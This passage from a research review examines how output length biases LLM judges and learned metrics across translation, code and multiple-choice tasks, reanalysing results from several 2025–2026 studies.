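For pointwise judging, the shift is the change in the average score. For pairwise judging, it is the change in the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the edited answer wins. Suppose that padding raises an answer's pointwise score by 0.1 points and a mistake lowers it by 1 point. Dividing the first shift by the second, ignoring sign, gives length a relative weight of 0.10. Suppose also that, in pairwise judging, padding raises the same answer's chance of winning from 50% to 65% and a mistake lowers it from 50% to 5%. The log-odds change by 0.62 and 2.94, giving a relative weight of 0.21. Length would then count about twice as much relative to correctness in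 the pairwise format, which would be good evidence that comparison increases the bias. Studies should report both shifts along with the ratio, because the ratio would also change if one format only made mistakes easier to notice.

A third format, in which the judge sees both answers but scores each one separately, could help explain any difference in length bias between pairwise and pointwise judging. If length affected these scores more than it affected ordinary pointwise scores, seeing the other answer would be enough to increase the bias. If length had a larger effect only when the judge had to choose a winner, the forced choice would be the more likely cause.

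## How the effect differs across tasks

A preference for longer outputs may be reasonable in one task and a mistake in another, because the value of extra length depends on the task. A longer answer to an open question may contain more useful information. A translation should convey what its source says, so a longer version adds nothing unless the shorter one left something out. Extra code can handle more cases, or it can do nothing. A multiple-choice question needs only the right option, though an explanation helps a reader check it.

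### Adding correct sentences to a translation

Quality-estimation metrics score a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. Some are learned metrics, which are models trained to output a score, much like reward models. Others are LLM judges that list the errors they find. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two learned metrics, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, and two LLM judges. Both judges used Gemini 2.5, one through the existing AutoMQM method and the other through a direct prompt.

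The researchers took professional translations from English into ten languages. Human editors had revised the translations, and the researchers treated them as free of errors. Each metric first scored a document's opening segment, which was one or two sentences long, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. The source text grew along with the translation, and each step added only correct content, so the score should have stayed the same.

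The scoring scheme subtracts 4 points for each minor error and 20 for each major one, on the 100-point scale used here. The table shows how far each language's score fell between one segment and five, ordered from smallest drop to largest.

| Metric | Type | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | Learned | 4.0 to 8.0 points |
| CometKiwi | Learned | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| AutoMQM with Gemini 2.5 | LLM judge | 1.7 to 5.3 |
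| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct prompt | LLM judge | 1.8 to 8.5 |

All four metrics gave longer translations lower scores in every language, and the LLM judges did about as badly as the learned metrics. MetricX scores fell for 80.1% of the 472 documents, and the share ranged from 68.8% in Arabic to 90.7% in Japanese. Each language had only 37 to 54 documents, so the exact ranking of languages is uncertain, as it was in BabelJudge.

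The drop does not necessarily mean that a judge becomes stricter as a text grows. Suppose that it wrongly marks *r* minor errors per segment, however long the passage is. A passage of *k* segments then loses 4*rk* points, and going from one segment to five lowers the score by

4*r* × 5 − 4*r* × 1 = 16*r*.

For the directly prompted Gemini judge, *r* would be between 0.11 and 0.53. About one false alarm in every two segments is therefore enough to explain even the largest drop. Real flaws that the editors missed would add up in the same way.

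Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large for a few real imperfections to explain. They may be right, but false alarms at a constant rate would produce the same drops. Counting the marked errors per segment would show whether the rate rises with length. Either way, the total score depends on length, so a developer who keeps only translations above a fixed score will discard too many long ones.

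### Translating the same text at two lengths

The second experiment kept the source fixed and varied only the length of the translation. Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, rephrased each translation five times. Zhang and colleagues selected the two versions that scored best on a metric that uses a reference translation, and discarded the pair if the scores were almost identical or too far apart. Two bilingual raters then checked each remaining pair, which stayed in the test only if both considered the quality unchanged.

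The table gives the share of pairs in which the shorter translation scored higher. A metric with no preference would be at 50%.

| Learned metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.0% | 51.7% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a consistent preference for shorter translations. With more than 800 pairs in each direction, the standard error is just under 2 percentage points, so only 56.0% and 60.4% are clearly above chance. Results also vary by language in both directions. CometKiwi favored the shorter version in 75.7% of the pairs from Japanese into English, but only 41.8% of those from English into German.

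In the two cases with a clear preference, the preference strengthens as the length difference grows. In the published counts, pooled over the ten languages, CometKiwi chooses the shorter English translation in 53% of pairs whose lengths differ by less than 20 tokens, 69% of those that differ by 20 to 40, and 71% of those that differ by 40 to 60. For MetricX on translations from English, the shares are 53%, 59% and 62%. The other two combinations of metric and translation direction show no steady rise.

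This experiment is much closer to a test of length bias than the first one, because a translator could choose between the two versions. However, it covers only the learned metrics. For LLM judges, the study shows that scores fall as a document gets longer, but it does not show which of two equally good translations of the same text the judges would score higher.

Zhang and colleagues trace the bias of learned metrics to their training data, in which long translations without errors are rare. MetricX could learn from this data to expect errors in any long text. Larger versions of the model had no weaker a preference for short translations. Training a version to predict errors per unit of length reduced the drop for passages of more than three segments, which supports the explanation. It does not obviously apply to the LLM judges, because Gemini is a general-purpose model.

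### Code that does nothing

Programs allow a stricter test than prose, because an experimenter can lengthen a program by adding code that never runs. The program behaves exactly as before, so a judge asked only whether it is correct has no reason to change its verdict. A human reviewer might object to the useless code, but only as a matter of style.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) lengthened programs with unused code as one of six tests of bias. They collected 200 beginner-level contest problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each problem. They added a dummy function to the top of every program. The function was working code from another problem, and the program never called it. Six LLM judges wrote out their reasoning and then classified each program as correct or incorrect.

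The paper reports accuracy separately for correct and incorrect programs. A judge that becomes more lenient gains accuracy on correct programs and loses it on incorrect ones, so half the difference between the two changes in accuracy measures its shift towards the verdict "correct". The table shows this shift in percentage points. A positive number means the judge approved more programs after the dummy function made them longer.

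| Judge | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Go | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.9 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −5.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.7 | +1.3 | −2.5 | −0.9 | −5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +2.0 | +2.9 | +1.9 | +4.0 | +4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.4 | +5.0 | −2.0 | +2.3 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | +3.0 | +0.6 | +3.2 | −4.1 |
| Average added length | 22% | 22% | 19% | 22% | 64% |

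Moon and colleagues find no clear direction overall in the effect of length. Each result is based on 400 programs, so shifts of a point or two may be noise. Still, in all five languages, GPT-4o approved fewer of the longer programs and Gemini 2.0 Flash approved more. The direction seems to depend on the judge, as it did when Lukassen and colleagues padded answers in prose.

Python stands out because five of the six judges approved fewer programs after a dummy function was added. This may reflect the relative size of the addition rather than the language itself. Python programs are short, so the function made them 64% longer on average, compared with about 20% in the other languages. A comparison between languages would need the same percentage increase in length for each.

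Moon and colleagues also varied the amount of useless code, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. The last column shows how often the judge approved a program that was wrong.

| Dummy functions | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight dummy functions made the correct programs almost six times as long, and the judge then approved more than half of the incorrect ones. This is a large effect, but it comes from the only judge that had already become more lenient in every language. GPT-4o might well have become stricter. Moon and colleagues also point out that dummy functions make a program look more complex as well as longer, so the test cannot show whether the judge responded to length or apparent complexity. The added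 code came from correct solutions to other problems, so its competence might also have made the whole program look more trustworthy.

Another edit in the same study isolates length somewhat better. It replaced variable names with random letters, which makes the program harder to read but does not change its behavior. With 24-letter names, the judges became more lenient in 80% of the cases tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash became stricter with one-letter names but more lenient with names of two letters or more, and its leniency kept increasing up to 48 letters. All these names are equally meaningless, so the increase is hard to explain by anything except their length or the impression of sophistication that long names give.

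The two edits had opposite effects on GPT-4o. Averaged over the five languages, adding dummy functions lowered its share of "correct" verdicts by 2.7 points, while using 24-letter names raised it by 2.1. The programs, judge and measure were the same in both cases, so a judge may not respond to length consistently even within one task.

### Telling the judge that a program is long

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) also reports a verbosity test for code, but the test does not lengthen the program. The paper describes adding a long note to one of two candidates to justify the program, but the printed prompt contains only a short remark calling the first candidate "extended" and "highly detailed" and the second "concise" and "to-the-point". If the experiment used that prompt, it measures how a judge reacts to a claim about length. Calling the second program "concise" may also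 count as praise.

The test has the advantage of using the same remark for several tasks and levels of difficulty. The table covers code generation, where the judges compared a correct program with an incorrect one and saw each pair in both orders. The last column shows the fall in how often the judge chose the program labelled as extended, averaged over pairs in which that program was correct and pairs in which it was wrong.

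| Judge | Difficulty | Accuracy without the remark | Fall for the "extended" program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | 91.5% | 5.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Medium | 74.1% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Easy | 57.1% | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Medium | 55.4% | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Hard | 46.9% | 28.5 |

Both judges became less likely to choose the program described as longer, whether or not it was correct. The effect was smallest on pairs where Qwen3-4B could usually tell which program was correct. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did little better than chance even on the easy pairs, and the remark about length swayed it strongly at every level of difficulty. A general Qwen model in this study gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs, so the Qwen3-4B figures may describe an unrepresentative part of the data.

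The fall was smallest for code repair (3 points for Qwen3-4B and 14 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B), larger for code generation (7 and 29), and largest for choosing between two unit tests (12 and 37). A unit test here is an input with its expected output.

Zhao and colleagues also list results for a GPT judge, but these should not count as a third measurement. In all twelve columns of results, the verbosity remark changes GPT's accuracy by the same number of points, to two decimal places, as it changes Qwen3-4B's when the correct program comes first. Results from two different models would not match this closely, so the table probably contains an error.

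### Nine sets of questions with known answers

*Inside the Unfair Judge* lets readers compare subjects while the judge and type of edit stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored answers one at a time, from 1 to 10, for 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks. The published table has plus and minus columns for verbosity. For the plus column, a language model added a few explanatory or transitional phrases to the answer. The minus column appears to refer to the concise rewrites, since the plus edit adds length and the paper's commonsense example contrasts a verbose version with a concise one.

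| Benchmark | Questions | Longer version | Apparently shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | +0.32 | −0.82 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | +0.27 | −0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | +0.19 | −0.69 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | +0.12 | −0.62 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | +0.10 | −0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | +0.08 | −0.45 |
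| SocialMaze | Social reasoning | +0.07 | −0.43 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +0.04 | −0.39 |

The numbers are average changes in score from the original answers, which averaged 5.84. Each has a standard error of about 0.07, and according to the paper, differences below 0.15 are too small to interpret. The order in the middle of the ranking is therefore unreliable, but the difference between GPQA and GSM8K is probably real.

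The two columns rank the benchmarks almost identically. If the minus column does refer to shorter answers, this judge tends to penalize brevity most in the subjects where it most rewards extra phrases. The penalty averages 0.60 points and the reward 0.16, but these averages are not directly comparable because the two edits may have changed the length by different amounts, and shortening can also remove a useful step.

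Differences in the size of the edit relative to the answer could also explain part of the ranking. A few extra phrases can make a two-sentence answer considerably longer but add little to the length of a long worked solution.

Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model, and the paper places it among the open judges most vulnerable to bias, so its nine verbosity results are weak evidence about the size of the effect in larger judges. They also don't allow a comparison between questions with known answers and open questions, because all nine benchmarks come with reference answers. TruthfulQA comes closest to an exception, since its questions also work as open prompts, and the effect there was among the smallest.

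### Does a checkable answer limit the effect?

Length may matter less when the judge can work out the answer. A small model can solve many school mathematics problems but few graduate-level science questions, and the effect was small on GSM8K but eight times as large on GPQA. Whether a question has a definite answer does not explain this difference, because GPQA questions have definite answers too, although CALM also found only a small excess for most judges on mathematics and science questions.

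Zhao and colleagues' results on difficulty fit this narrower version, although they concern a remark about length. The CommonsenseQA result fits less well, because the effect was substantial even though everyday questions should be easier for the judge than graduate-level ones. The benchmark results also suggest that the judge was easier to influence in general when the questions were hard, not only through length. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a statement that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised scores by 1.15 points on GPQA and 0.41 on GSM8K.

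In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues inserted one error into the first segment of a German or Chinese translation and again added correct segments. MetricX's score varied less as the text grew when the error was major, but a minor error made little difference. A major error may therefore reduce the influence of length on a learned metric. The LLM judge in this test, AutoMQM with Gemini, showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

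The results on code count against the broad version of the explanation. Running a contest program can settle whether it is correct, yet adding useless functions led Gemini 2.0 Flash to approve more incorrect programs. Moon and colleagues tried to make correctness easier to check by having the judge write test cases and work through them. With one useless function added, the shift towards "correct" was 4.6 points, compared with 4.3 under the ordinary prompt. The judge only reasoned about the tests and never ran them, so its mistakes about what the program does could persist. Running the tests would make a judge's opinion of correctness largely unnecessary.

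Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they planted mistakes in answers. Padding the flawed answer still changed many verdicts, even though each pair also contained a sound one. Knowing which answer is correct helps the experimenter, but it does little to protect a judge that overlooks the error.

### Does a fixed ideal size lead to a penalty?

Another possible explanation is that judges penalize length when the ideal output has a roughly fixed size. A translation should be about as long as its source requires, and a unit test needs only an input and an output. Consistent with this, learned metrics tended to favor the shorter of two translations, and the remark that a program was "extended" had the largest negative effect in the unit-test task.

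The falling scores for longer documents also come from translation, but they do not support this explanation. The source grew at the same rate as the translation, so even the longest translation was the right length for its source. Only the second translation experiment tests the idea, and its evidence is limited to learned metrics and two of the four combinations.

The unit-test result could also arise because judges are easier to sway when they are uncertain. Both Qwen judges were least accurate on unit tests and most accurate on code repair, so either explanation would give the same ranking of the three tasks, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

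The fixed-size explanation does not easily account for the results on multiple-choice questions. The ideal answer can be a single letter, but Llama 3.1 8B gave higher scores to slightly longer answers and apparently lower scores to concise ones. A judge might favor answers that include reasoning even when the task does not require it. In school mathematics, where the final answer is also short, four of five reward models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, while the Llama judge's scores barely changed when a few phrases were added. That difference could come from the judges or from the much larger edit in the reward-model test.

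Comparisons between translation, code and ordinary questions are weaker still, because no judge received the same edit in all three. Gemini models gave longer translations lower scores but approved longer programs more often. The translation study tested Gemini 2.5 and added correct content, while the code study tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and added code that never runs. The opposite results may therefore come from the task, the model or the type of edit.

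### Tasks with only correlations

For some tasks, including clinical questions, customer complaints and tasks with images, the evidence still consists of correlations in unedited outputs. The same appears to be true of summarization, where a controlled edit is harder to design than in translation. Adding a true but minor detail from the source keeps a summary accurate but may still make it worse, because summaries should omit minor details. Repeating a point in other words would test how the judge responds to redundancy, but a reader with a strict word limit would be right to prefer the original. An experiment would have to state the intended length and use human readers to measure how much worse a summary becomes when it exceeds that length.
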